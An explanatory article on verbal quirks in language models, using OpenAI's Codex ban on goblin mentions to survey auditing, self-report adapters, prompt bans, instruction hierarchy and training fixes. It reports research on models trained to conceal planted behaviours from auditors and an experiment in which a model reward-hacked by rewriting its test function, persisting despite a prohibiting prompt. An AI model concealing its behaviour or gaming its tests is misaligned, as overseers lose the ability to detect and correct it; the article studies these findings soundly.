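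The researchers then gave the auditor extra tools, one at a time. The best was a helper model that wrote many varied texts for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. When the auditor had to write the texts itself, the tool made no difference, partly because the auditor never used it in two-thirds of runs. Tools that read the target's internal activations helped with some of the easier models, but the best prompting tools did better. The average success rate across all the tools was only 22.2 per cent for the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the more effective training in concealment.

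The results on undisguised behaviours are more relevant to verbal quirks than the averages are. The auditor reliably identified flattery and self-promotion through conversation because the models displayed them in ordinary answers. Mentions of goblins are equally undisguised. But the auditor had trouble with the planted behaviour most like a verbal quirk, which was growing drastically peppier during a conversation. In some runs it could read summaries of test conversations that directly described the rising enthusiasm, and it still mistook this for sycophancy.

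Sheshadri and colleagues caution that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge diffusely during training. A rare quirk, such as an occasional mention of goblins, would be even harder to find because an auditor could finish its investigation without seeing an example. The benchmark may also underrate auditors, because the researchers didn't remove the quirks that Llama already had. An auditor that reported one of those would have found a real habit but received no credit for it.

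#### Asking the model

Asking a model about its habits is the simplest approach, but the answers may not help. Prasanna and colleagues note that the AuditBench models that learned from example conversations rarely described their behaviour when asked, even before they were trained to conceal it. Verbal quirks also come from examples and rewards, so a model that habitually mentions goblins may be no better at describing that habit.

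Some researchers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own behaviour. One earlier method, Introspection Adapters, trains a single adapter on many models with known behaviours and then attaches it to new models. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested this method on seven versions of Qwen3-14B with planted behaviours and an eighth with none. One version switched to French when a rare marker appeared in the prompt. Another formatted its answers like a computer terminal if the user included a personal aside in brackets.

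The share of reports that correctly described the planted behaviour ranged from zero to 100 per cent, depending on the behaviour and how the model had been fine-tuned. Where the adapter failed, more than 95 per cent of its reports described a specific behaviour that the model didn't have. A developer who relied on it could spend weeks looking for the source of a quirk that didn't exist.

The method that Kutsyk and Zieliński published in July 2026 trains a separate adapter for each model, using the data from that model's fine-tuning. They run the model on up to 500 of its training prompts and an equal number of ordinary ones, recording its activations just before it begins each answer. Subtracting the averages gives a direction that should represent what the model learned:

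behaviour direction = average activation on training prompts − average activation on ordinary prompts

They then train the adapter to answer general questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" while pushing the model's activations towards that direction. If the push is too strong, the model performs the habit instead of describing it, for instance by replying in French. To prevent this, the researchers use 168 pairs of answers, one of which mentions a style in plain English while the other adopts it. The difference between the two gives a second direction, which helps keep the reports in plain English.

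The new adapters detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports. When the researchers replaced the behaviour direction with a random one, the correct reports disappeared, which suggests that the adapters used what the model had learned.

This method would be harder to use on a quirk like the goblins. In most of the test datasets, at least three in ten examples showed the planted behaviour, so the behaviour strongly affected the average. A word scattered thinly through the data from several training stages would hardly affect the average, and the developer would first have to guess which stage's data to use. Self-reports are better suited to checking a model after a single round of fine-tuning, and even then developers should confirm them with a count.

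### Why standard tests miss quirks

Most standard tests measure something that a quirk doesn't affect. A maths test checks the result and a coding test checks whether the program runs, so mentioning a goblin in the explanation doesn't change the score. Even a harmful change of persona can leave these scores unchanged. According to Wu and colleagues, the error-prone warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained kept their standard benchmark scores. OpenAI's pre-release tests also did not detect the excessive praise in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

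Tests of conversational manner come closer to catching a quirk, but they usually score one answer or one conversation at a time. A judge who scores 1,000 answers separately could reasonably approve every one that mentions a goblin. The overuse becomes visible only when someone counts the mentions across the whole set. User ratings have the same weakness, because a person who likes an answer has no reason to mark it down for a joke that thousands of other people are also reading.

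Developers run large tests for habits they already worry about. Anthropic ran about 4,000 automated investigations of each model and gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. It could measure sycophancy this way because it had defined the habit in advance.

Broader audits tend to focus on dangerous behaviour. One of the tools Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor was Petri, which runs test conversations from 106 short instructions, many of which give the model a chance to commit serious sabotage. The researchers kept the 50 conversations with the highest combined scores for concerning and bizarre behaviour. A conversation in which the model helped with a spreadsheet and mentioned a goblin once would probably have scored too low to be kept.

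## What a suppressing instruction says and does

The sentence that OpenAI added to Codex's base instructions for GPT-5.5 begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and makes an exception for anything "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instructions for earlier models in the same file don't contain that sentence.

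### The Codex ban, part by part

A list of the six overused creatures is easy to apply, but a model that tends to use creature metaphors could follow it and still attribute a bug to an unlisted creature, such as an imp. Adding the phrase "other animals or creatures" covers imps, but it also covers frogs, which the model mostly mentions for legitimate reasons.

Such a wide ban needs an exception because programmers often use the names of creatures. A program that runs in the background is called a daemon, a finished process that still has an entry in the system's records is a zombie, and a trial release to a few users is a canary. Somebody writing a fantasy game may also need help with a goblin character. OpenAI doesn't explain the two adverbs, but "relevant" alone would have been a weak condition, since calling a stubborn bug a goblin could be considered relevant to the bug.

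The sentence still leaves a lot to the model's judgment. Taken literally, "talk about" refers to the subject of a conversation, and a model that blames "a little caching goblin" is talking about a cache. The model has to read the phrase as "mention" for the instruction to cover this case. A very strict reading could also rule out a useful answer. If a game's code contains a class called Goblin and the user asks only why a test is failing, the model couldn't name the class that caused the failure, because the query doesn't mention it. A capable model will probably get both cases right.

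The ban seems to appear twice because the instructions have separate lists of rules for two kinds of message. Docs.rs' *lha 1.0.2*, the listing for a coding agent that reuses Codex's instructions, reproduces them with the agent's name changed to LHA. The ban is the last item in the list for the agent's final answer, and it also appears in the list for the short updates the agent sends while it works. The personality description is in a separate slot that the program can fill with different text, so the ban applies under every personality.

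Neither list is about the code the agent writes. In *The Goblin Incident*, a post on a blog about Codex, Vaughan reports that goblins also appeared in code comments and variable names, but quotes no examples.

Several neighbouring rules seem to have a similar history. OpenAI tells the model never to end an answer with an "If you want" sentence, not to rely on "seam", "cut" or "safe-cut" as filler, and never to praise its plan by contrasting it with an obviously worse one. The model should also vary its sentences so that its updates don't "fall into a drumbeat". OpenAI doesn't give reasons for these rules, but it probably wouldn't have forbidden "safe-cut" unless a model had been overusing it.

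The personality text makes the ban harder to follow. It describes the agent as "intelligent, playful, curious, and deeply present" and calls for wry humour and "unguarded fun". The rule just before the ban requires the tone of the final answer to match it. The model therefore has to sound playful without using one of its habitual ways of doing so.

The instructions also break some of their own rules. They include a creature metaphor, in a warning against answering "an older ghost still lingering in the thread", and say that users should feel they are meeting "another subjectivity, not a mirror". Language models tend to pick up the style of the text they are given, so these phrases might weaken the rules, though OpenAI has published no test of this.

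### Running Codex without the ban

Codex CLI keeps a copy of its instructions on the user's own computer, where the user can change them. OpenAI's command for removing the ban works in four steps:

1. It creates an empty temporary file.
2. It extracts the GPT-5.5 instructions from Codex's stored list of models.
3. It drops every line that contains "goblins", with or without capitals, and saves the rest in the temporary file.
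4. It starts Codex with GPT-5.5 and uses that file as the instructions.

Each copy of the ban takes up one line, and no other line mentions goblins, so the command removes only the ban. It doesn't change the stored list, so the ban returns the next time the user starts Codex normally.

The command also allows a cleaner experiment than deleting the whole system prompt. A tester could run the same tasks with and without those two lines, keeping the playful personality in both cases, and count the mentions of goblins. OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison, so outsiders don't know how much the ban reduced these mentions.

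### Whether later models still have it

Vaughan complains that the ban uses up tokens in every session, whether the user is building a fantasy game or a banking program, and calls this an "instruction tax". The goblin ban alone uses very few tokens. Its two copies total 50 words out of more than 3,500, and the file lists a context window of 272,000 tokens for GPT-5.5. The complaint is stronger against a prompt with dozens of such fixes.

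In July 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 and published advice to write shorter prompts. Vaughan's *Outcome-First Prompting* (2026) reports that leaner system prompts raised scores in the company's internal coding-agent tests by 10 to 15 per cent and cut the number of tokens by 41 to 66 per cent. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* repeats the advice for a later model and recommends that developers revisit their instruction files to avoid "bloated context".

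Indirect evidence suggests that the creature ban disappeared from Codex's instructions around the time of GPT-5.6. DeepSeek's *Integrate with Codex*, a guide to running DeepSeek's models inside Codex, supplies instructions that still introduce the model as Codex, "an agent based on GPT-5". The guide requires Codex version 0.144 or later. *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144*, a code change by sayan-oai, includes a note that OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 instructions in that series of versions.

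DeepSeek's copy doesn't mention goblins or any of the other creatures. It also omits the rules about "seam" and "If you want", and describes the personality as "curious" and "rich" but no longer "playful". The rule against praising a plan by contrast is unchanged.

DeepSeek may have edited the text, so it doesn't prove what OpenAI sends. If the copy is accurate, OpenAI may have dropped the ban because later training had reduced the habit, or because it was shortening the whole prompt. OpenAI's public prompting guide for GPT-6 has a list of phrases to forbid, which doesn't include any creatures. But the guide is advice for other developers, so it doesn't show what Codex itself sends.

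### Lists of forbidden phrases

OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model before GPT-6.2, "may use recurring phrases across sessions". It offers developers a ready-made instruction to reduce them. The instruction forbids certain words and phrases, including "delve", "foster", "leverage", "genuinely" and "it's worth noting". It also covers broader patterns, such as a question the writer immediately answers, a closing summary that starts "In short", and invented labels like "exact-head checks".

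The instruction also forbids "X, not Y" when Y is an alternative the user didn't ask about, so the model has to distinguish empty contrasts from real ones. The ban on hyphenated descriptions even rules out "well-known" and "long-term".

Other passages in the guide describe the writing OpenAI wants. The model should write clear paragraphs that each develop one main idea, state the main point early, and use "familiar words, concrete examples, and precise verbs". Banning one phrase makes others more likely, and a model that is told not to write "genuinely" can write "truly" just as often. Unlike a ban, a description of the desired style influences what replaces the forbidden phrase. The goblin ban offers no replacement for the metaphor, although another rule in the same list calls for "plain, idiomatic engineering prose with some life in it".

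OpenAI gives no measurements of how well these instructions work and advises developers to test them on their own tasks. The instructions also interfere with each other. The passage about paragraphs permits lists only when the information is "genuinely parallel", so a developer who copies it alongside the passage about words to avoid gives the model an example of one of those words.

Anthropic has used similar rules against filler and flattery. In its published 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it told the model to answer directly, without affirmations such as "Certainly". In the May 2025 prompts for the Claude 4 models, it told them to answer directly and never start by praising the user's question or idea.

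The flattery rule identifies the habit by its purpose and its position in the reply, so it doesn't need to list every adjective. The reply can still include praise for a good plan later on. Unlike the goblin ban, the rule has no exception for when the words are appropriate, so even an excellent question gets no opening compliment. Omitting a deserved compliment does little harm, but a creature ban without an exception would prevent Codex from helping somebody program a goblin.

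### How an instruction changes the odds

A suppressing instruction, like any other text in the input, works by changing the scores from which the software calculates the next token's probabilities. The model gives every token in its vocabulary such a score, called a logit:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

A ban in the model's input usually lowers the logit for "goblin", but softmax gives every token with a finite logit a probability above zero. Only a program that intervenes while tokens are being chosen can rule a word out completely.

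The log-odds introduced earlier make the effect easy to calculate. Suppose that 2 per cent of answers mention goblins without the ban, and that the ban lowers the log-odds of a mention by 4:

Before: log(0.02 / 0.98) ≈ −3.89

After: −3.89 − 4 = −7.89

New rate: 1 / (1 + e^7.89) ≈ 0.00037, or 0.037 per cent

In a million answers, the number that mention goblins falls from 20,000 to about 370. Most users would never see one, but a popular product would still produce plenty for people to post online.

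The word has more chances to appear when an agent writes many messages. Codex's GPT-5.5 instructions call for an update every 30 seconds, or 120 an hour. If each update had an independent 2 per cent chance of mentioning a goblin, 91 per cent of one-hour sessions would include at least one mention. With the ban, the figure would be 4.4 per cent.

The same fall in log-odds leaves more mentions of goblins in conversations where they were already likely. If the user has been joking about goblins, the next answer might have a 50 per cent chance of mentioning one, which means log-odds of zero. Lowering the log-odds by 4 reduces that chance to 1.8 per cent, nearly 50 times the rate in ordinary answers.

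Real instructions lower the log-odds by different amounts in different contexts. A good one would lower them a lot when the user is fixing a spreadsheet and hardly at all when the user is designing a dungeon. The exception in the Codex ban is meant to do this, but a model that applies its "absolutely and unambiguously" wording very strictly might leave out a creature that the user wanted.

### Which instruction wins

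The effect of an instruction also depends on its place in OpenAI's chain of command, which ranks the company's instructions first, then developers', then users'. Markers in the input identify the source of each piece of text, but they don't enforce the ranking, so the model has to learn from training how to treat each source.

In a 2024 paper called *The Instruction Hierarchy*, OpenAI researchers described a way to train models to give priority to higher-ranked instructions. For some training examples, they split a request into compatible instructions, placed these at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In other examples, a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

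Suppose a company's system prompt forbids creature metaphors. If a user asks for a wry tone, the model should follow both instructions by being wry without those metaphors. If the user asks it to call every bug a goblin, the model should follow the company's rule, which ranks above the user's request. The Codex ban might allow the goblins, because it exempts creatures relevant to the user's query, and the request arguably makes them relevant. The model therefore has to decide whether instructions conflict before it applies the ranking.

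Developers don't always see every instruction that ranks above theirs. In *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison describes a small test of GPT-5 from August 2025. The request, sent through the API, was "current date", and the system prompt was only "speak french". The model gave the correct date in French, so OpenAI must have supplied the date in its own text.

Willison concluded that a developer's prompt doesn't replace the hidden one, and presumed that the hidden one takes precedence. The test supports only the first claim. Giving the date and speaking French don't conflict, so the answer can't show which prompt takes precedence when the two do.

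Another user extracted what appears to be the hidden text. It sets the default level of detail at 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, with instructions to defer to developers and users about length. A company can therefore give a high-priority style instruction and still let others change the style.

Coding agents also read instructions from files, including AGENTS.md, which holds guidance for a project, and "skills", which explain how to do particular tasks. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to these files than earlier models were, and that conflicts between them may make it stop work early. It advises developers to add a sentence giving the user's instructions precedence over a skill's. Codex's GPT-5.5 instructions similarly give the newer message precedence when two user messages contradict each other while the agent is working.

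### Why developers start with the prompt

Changing the system prompt is usually the fastest way to correct a released model's behavior. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By its own account, it changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly, then began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. That took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

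In copies that users extracted, the new prompt included instructions to be direct and avoid ungrounded flattery. The episode is weak evidence of how well these instructions worked, because OpenAI began restoring the old model the next day. But it shows why a developer would use a prompt even when a better fix is available, since the new prompt could reduce the flattery while OpenAI replaced the model.

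OpenAI could not get rid of the goblins by going back to the previous model, GPT-5.4, because it also mentioned them. Training another model would have taken much longer than editing a file. The company could have delayed GPT-5.5, but that would have been a drastic way to remove an odd metaphor from a coding agent.

xAI also turned to prompts in July 2025, when Grok 4 had two more serious problems. Asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and found a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". Asked what it thought about something, it searched for the opinions of xAI or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Willison reports that xAI added one instruction to rely on independent analysis and another to avoid web searches about Grok's identity. The company later extended the instruction about searches with the words "even when asked". It could correct the wording as soon as it found a gap,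 without another round of training.

A developer can also add the same passage to several models' prompts. In November 2025, according to Willison, Anthropic added a passage to the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 that lets the model respond to insults without apologising and insist on kindness. Anthropic added it to the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 too.

A developer can delete a harmful instruction as quickly as they added it, so a prompt is a sensible place to try a broad rule like the creature ban, whose side effects are hard to predict. Meanwhile, OpenAI removed the reward that had favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words from its training data, but these changes could help only models it had not yet trained.

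## Where suppressing instructions fail

### Conversations without the instruction

OpenAI added the creature ban to Codex's base instructions, so it didn't apply to ChatGPT. In May 2026, a few days after reading about the ban, an editor at TidBITS noticed goblins in a long ChatGPT conversation about a presentation. The editor's article lists eight examples, including "goblin math behind a receptionist voice" and a "Tiny ribbon goblin, wearing a Microsoft badge". OpenAI had also changed its rewards and training data, but too late to affect the models then in use. None of its fixes could therefore have prevented the goblins, although the article's headline says the obsession "evades" them.

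This is only an anecdote. All eight goblins came from one conversation, where each mention probably made the next more likely, and one of them refers back to "the same file-format goblin we ran into with Keynote". The editor had also just read about goblins and would have been quick to notice them. The article ends with the editor's new custom instruction against goblins and doesn't report whether it worked.

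In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) describe Lita, a companion chatbot they ran for about a month in the Slack workspace of nine colleagues. Lita tended to write poetically. The prompt for its messages forbade this and named nine expressions to avoid, but the prompt for its notes about itself had no such rule. The same model wrote both, yet the nine expressions appeared in about 1 per cent of the messages and 17.4 per cent of the notes. Part of the gap may arise because a note about oneself invites more reflection than a chat message.

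The model's developers can include a ban in every prompt they write, but companies that build products on GPT-5.5 through the API write their own prompts, which may not forbid mentioning goblins.

### Habits that outlast a contrary prompt

Sometimes a system prompt does not fully override training. In a side experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests. The original model accepted none, and the fine-tuned one accepted all of them when it had no system prompt. A system prompt telling the fine-tuned model to refuse cut the rate to 26.2 per cent. When the researchers instead told the original model to accept harmful requests, it accepted only 76.1 per cent of them.

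A prohibition did even less in their reinforcement learning experiment, in which Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on coding problems by redefining the function that tested its code so that any solution passed. After training, the model cheated in 53.6 per cent of answers under a prompt that forbade this, compared with 41.8 per cent without a system prompt. The standard deviations were 8.7 and 6.2 points, so the prohibition may not have increased cheating, but the rate remained far above the original zero.

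Both results come from a model with only 4 billion weights, and neither behaviour is a verbal quirk. Cheating earned the model full marks during training, so it learned to cheat as a way of completing the task. Mentioning a goblin in a bug report doesn't help complete a task, and a larger model might stop doing it more readily when told to.

### Naming the forbidden word

Codex's instructions have to mention goblins to forbid them, and some researchers suspect that mentioning a word makes a model more likely to use it. The idea comes from psychology, where Daniel Wegner and colleagues described in 1987 how telling people not to think of a white bear can make them think of it more often.

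*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) applied the idea to language models as the "Pink Elephant Problem". According to the paper, mentioning a topic in a prompt makes a model more likely to bring it up, even if the prompt forbids the topic. In the paper's task, the model must avoid one topic and discuss an alternative, such as British universities instead of American ones.

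Later experiments disagree about how often naming a word backfires. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2,500 prompts that call for a one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". A second version of each prompt told the model not to use the expected word. A curve fitted to 40,000 answers under the ban gives

P(breaking the ban) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

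where P₀ is the word's probability without the ban and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the earlier preference formulas. When P₀ was below 0.2, the model broke the ban in 5 per cent of answers. When P₀ was at least 0.8, it did so in 44 per cent.

The low end of this range is more relevant to the word "goblin", which is rarely the most likely next one. In 942 of the 1,004 prompts with P₀ below 0.2, the model's top answer under the ban was a different word, and the ban lowered the forbidden word's probability by an average of 2 percentage points. In the other 62, the top answer was the forbidden word, and the ban raised its probability by an average of 41 points. These rounded averages imply that banning an unlikely word made it slightly more likely overall, by between 0.2 and 1.2 points.

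Across all 2,500 prompts, naming the word raised its probability in about 16 per cent of cases. Rana concludes that most failures happen because the ban has too little effect, not because it backfires. The study tested only one model, so it's unclear whether the result applies to others.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports a more general rebound. The study gave nine open models prompts of the form "Do not mention X", followed by as many as 1,024 tokens of filler text, and then measured the probability of X. X rebounded most when the filler was about a related subject. GPT-OSS-20B, the largest recent model in the group, showed little or no rebound.

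This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The paper's main measure compares the probability of X with its probability after the longest filler, not with its probability when X was never mentioned. A word may be more likely soon after it appears in the input, whether or not "do not" precedes it. Some of the nine models were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. The researchers also measured probabilities without having the models write anything.

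When a model does write, the ban usually seems to work. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for short descriptions, such as one of an arctic environment. The model mentioned the tracked concept, such as a white bear, in 10.0 per cent of answers without a ban and in none with one. The zero may be an artefact, because the researchers excluded answers that broke the ban from their analyses of suppression.

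They also trained simple classifiers to detect the concept in the model's activations. The signal was much stronger under a ban than when the prompt didn't mention the concept, but weaker than when the prompt asked for it. A ban therefore seems to activate the concept inside the model without making the model write about it.

The clearest evidence for listing forbidden words in the prompt comes from Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a target word without using the words on a card. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had open models play with 194 Italian cards. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules in 34.0 per cent of its descriptions when the prompt didn't list the forbidden words and 91.2 per cent when it did. For gpt-oss-20b with reasoning off, the rate rose from 24.7 to 72.2 per cent. With reasoning on and the list in the prompt, it reached 97.4 per cent,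 and the remaining violations were words related to the forbidden ones, such as other forms of the same root.

The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. If the question is about the capital of France and the model may not answer "Paris", it has no good answer left. A Taboo player can always describe the target in other words. The Codex ban is more like Taboo in that respect, because a coding agent can write "a caching fault" instead of "a little caching goblin" and lose nothing. But Taboo cards list words that players would otherwise use often, so a ban can greatly reduce their use. The word "goblin" is unlikely in most answers even without a ban, so if naming it makes it even slightly more likely, that increase could cancel out the benefit.

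### Long conversations

A model that follows an instruction in its first answer may have stopped following it by its fiftieth. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 50-turn conversations in which the user sets a rule, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and then asks ordinary questions. Another language model checked every answer. The table gives the average fall in accuracy between the first turn and the last for 11 models.

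| Rules in the conversation | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rule from the start | 26% |
| Three rules from the start | 38% |
| One rule at first, two more added later | 63% |

When the user replaced a rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its starting level, then often declined faster than before.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12 per cent with a single rule. It was the only commercial model in the test, and a small one, so the largest commercial models may do better. When a conversation became too long for a model's context window, the researchers dropped part of it, and this may have removed the rule.

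Like these rules from users, a system prompt can weaken over a conversation. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes a test of the system prompt "answer only in French" on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a user who wrote in English. French made up 90 per cent of the replies at first and between 81 and 87 per cent in later turns. About a fifth of the conversations included another language.

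When the researchers made the model pay more attention to the system prompt, it seemed to keep to French better, although 32 conversations per setting are too few to be sure. In a separate test, where they forced the model to write answers of a fixed length, the extra attention raised the share of answers whose second half discussed the instruction from 19 per cent to between 56 and 69 per cent. Increasing attention to a ban on mentioning creatures might similarly make Codex talk about the ban.

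*DIAL* (2026) also attributes the drift to the model paying less attention to the instruction as the conversation grows. In one experiment, a model had learned to adopt a style when its input contained a line describing that style. When the line appeared only in the first turn, the model stopped using the style from the second turn onwards.

Codex sends its base instructions with every request, so the ban is always in the input. In a long session, however, a lot of code and conversation can come between the ban and the agent's next message. If the agent mentions a goblin, that message also stays in the input, and the model may copy the mention later.

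### Substitutes

Lita largely avoided the expressions on its banned list but remained somewhat poetic. Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that "satisfying a lexical blocklist is not the same as changing register". After adjusting for length, Lita used words for sounds and other sensations, which weren't on the list, a little over twice as often as its users did. One user complained that Lita "had a strong fixation on sound". The ban also worked better on words than on punctuation. The prompt explicitly forbade ellipses, but 13.0 per cent of Lita's replies still contained one.

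However, the figures don't show that the ban caused the sensory words, which were about twice as common in Lita's notes, where no ban applied. If anything, the ban seems to have reduced them too, though by much less than the words it named.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also found that when Llama was told not to mention a concept, its answers avoided the concept but were slightly closer to it in meaning than answers to prompts that had never mentioned it. After an instruction not to mention self-harm, for example, the model often turned to crisis management and psychiatric care. The equivalent for a verbal quirk would be an agent that stops mentioning goblins but starts mentioning caves. The average shift in Llama's answers was small, at 0.012 on the researchers' similarity scale.

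A rhetorical habit is harder to forbid than a word because it has no fixed vocabulary. A user of OpenAI's developer forum noticed that characters in GPT-5.6's stories constantly picked at each other's wording. In *GPT-5.6 dialogue behavior*, the user describes asking several models for six unrelated scenes, first without restrictions and then with a prompt that forbade the habit. In that prompt, the user described the pattern in general terms, ruled out equivalent forms, and asked for dialogue with ignored questions, changes of subject and other features of ordinary talk.

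GPT-5.6 used the pattern less often under this prompt but still produced new versions of it. In one scene, a character says that some people need "the seventh", and another replies, "They want the seventh. Need belongs to another category." The test was informal, as the user ran most conditions only once and knew which model had written each result when judging it. But it suggests that describing a habit thoroughly, instead of listing examples, doesn't always prevent substitutes.

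Substitution is more serious when the banned phrase was a symptom of another problem. Wu and colleagues warn that a list of banned phrases can change a model's wording without changing its judgments. A chatbot told not to write "Great idea!" can still approve a terrible plan, and a developer who counts only the phrase will think the flattery has stopped.

### Lost legitimate uses

The Codex ban makes an exception for relevant creatures, but a model could still apply it too strictly. If a user asks for three enemies for the first level of a fantasy game without naming any, the model might suggest bandits, a rolling boulder and a corrupt tax collector. The user might be happy with these and would have no way of knowing that the instruction had ruled out goblins, the obvious choice.

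Counting goblin mentions wouldn't reveal this either, because the count falls whether the model drops the silly ones or the useful ones. Developers therefore also need test requests in which goblins belong, to check that the ban doesn't change those answers. The small LessWrong experiment can't show whether the Codex prompt suppresses useful mentions, because its question about fantasy produced too few goblins even without the prompt.

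Some models extend an instruction to things it doesn't mention. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked 12 models to write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to write flowing prose and avoid Markdown, the codes used for headings, lists and bold type. The instruction didn't mention em dashes, which aren't part of Markdown. Claude Opus 4.6 still went from 9.09 em dashes per 1,000 words to 0.19, while GPT-4.1 only went from 10.62 to 9.10.

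For comparison, eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12 per essay. Few readers will miss the dashes, but an instruction that affected vocabulary as widely could remove words a text needs.

A ban may also make writing vaguer. In the Taboo experiment, Candussio and colleagues gave Gemma's descriptions to a second copy of Gemma and checked whether the target word's first token was among the ten that the copy rated most likely. It was for 11.3 per cent of the descriptions written under an instruction, and for 17.0 per cent of those written while software blocked the forbidden words instead. The researchers suspect that the instruction made the model too cautious. However, they found no consistent loss of quality compared with descriptions written without any ban.

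### Old rules in long prompts

Developers often respond to a weak instruction by making it longer. The first version of Lita's prompt had one line telling it not to "become poem-like". When Lita still did, one of its developers replaced the line with a list of banned expressions and worked examples, then revised them three days later. A chatbot with a dozen such habits could soon have pages of rules.

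A model may have trouble following many instructions at once. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 simultaneous rules on matters such as answer length, opening words, and words to include or avoid. With 80 or more rules, no model produced an answer that followed all of them. It made no difference whether the rules were in the system prompt or the user's message, or whether they appeared as a list, a table or prose.

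Complete success is a harsh standard, though. If a model follows each of 80 rules 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of them in only about 9 per cent of answers:

0.97^80 ≈ 0.087

A prompt with 80 rules could therefore fail this test constantly even if its goblin ban worked nearly every time. The result is stronger evidence against relying on the whole list than against relying on any one rule.

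Rules also tend to stay in system prompts after the habits they target have faded. In Freeburg's main test, GPT-5.4 used 1.43 em dashes per 1,000 words without any instruction, less than half the average for the human essays. Codex's instructions for the next model, GPT-5.5, still included a reminder not to use em dashes unless the user asks for them. If the rule was left over from older models, it had little to suppress. But OpenAI may have had another reason for it, such as keeping text plain in a terminal window, or GPT-5.5 may have used more em dashes than GPT-5.4.

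This is one reason to follow OpenAI's advice, published with GPT-5.6, to shorten prompts. A developer can delete one rule at a time and again count how often the habit appears across a few thousand ordinary requests. If the count doesn't change, the rule was unnecessary. Testing a rule against a rare word like "goblin" requires a much larger sample.

### Em dashes and newer models

Some of these failures may be less common in newer models. In November 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT had begun to follow custom instructions not to use em dashes, which many readers regard as a sign of AI writing. Freeburg tested a similar instruction a few months later, but put it in the request itself and used the API instead of ChatGPT. The table shows how often four models used em dashes without any instruction, and how much of that rate remained under two stricter requests.

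| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words, no instruction | Share left after forbidding Markdown | Share left after also forbidding em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 71% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 55% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 2% | none |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 20% | none |

The two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used no em dashes when told not to, while GPT-4.1 kept a third of its em dashes. This is consistent with Altman's announcement, but GPT-5.4 is a poor test of it because its ten essays contained only seven or eight em dashes (0.75 per 1,000 words) even without the instruction. OpenAI seems to have already reduced the habit in training. Claude Opus 4.6 is better evidence that a prompt can eliminate a strong habit, because it used plenty of em dashes without an instruction. It used almost none when the request ruled out Markdown, and none when the request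 also ruled out em dashes.

The difference was larger in longer essays. When Freeburg asked for 5,000 words, GPT-4.1 used 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words without an instruction and 6.97 with the ban, so it kept about half of them, compared with a third in the shorter essays. The ban reduced Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 12.91 to zero. The test covered only three topics, but the results suggest that older models become less likely to follow a ban as they write, while at least one newer model keeps following it.

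An em dash is also unusually easy to avoid. It is a single character, and a comma, colon or full stop can replace it in any legitimate use. Avoiding it doesn't require judging whether it is relevant. A ban on creature metaphors requires more interpretation.

Reasoning before answering seems to help. In Taboo, gpt-oss-20b scored 97.4 per cent when it reasoned first and 72.2 per cent when it didn't, with no other difference between the two. A model that reasons can draft a sentence and replace a forbidden word before the user sees anything.

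The forum user's test suggests the opposite. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 largely abandoned the forbidden style of dialogue when told to, while GPT-5.6 kept returning to it. But the user ran the older models on Arena's website and GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, which adds its own system prompt, so the app may account for some of the difference.

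## Repairs in training and in the choice of words

Instead of forbidding a verbal quirk in the prompt, developers can change what the model learns, adjust its activations while it runs, or have software reject certain words as the model picks them. In addition to the Codex ban, OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered its training data for creature words.

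### What OpenAI changed

Retiring Nerdy was the quickest of the three because it required no training. The preset accounted for 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions and 2.5 per cent of responses. If its users then saw goblins only as often as everyone else did, the new total would have been

33.3 / 0.975 ≈ 34.2 per cent of the old one

or about a third. That third came from conversations that had never used the preset, so retiring it did nothing for them. It also took the style away from people who had chosen it and may have liked the goblins.

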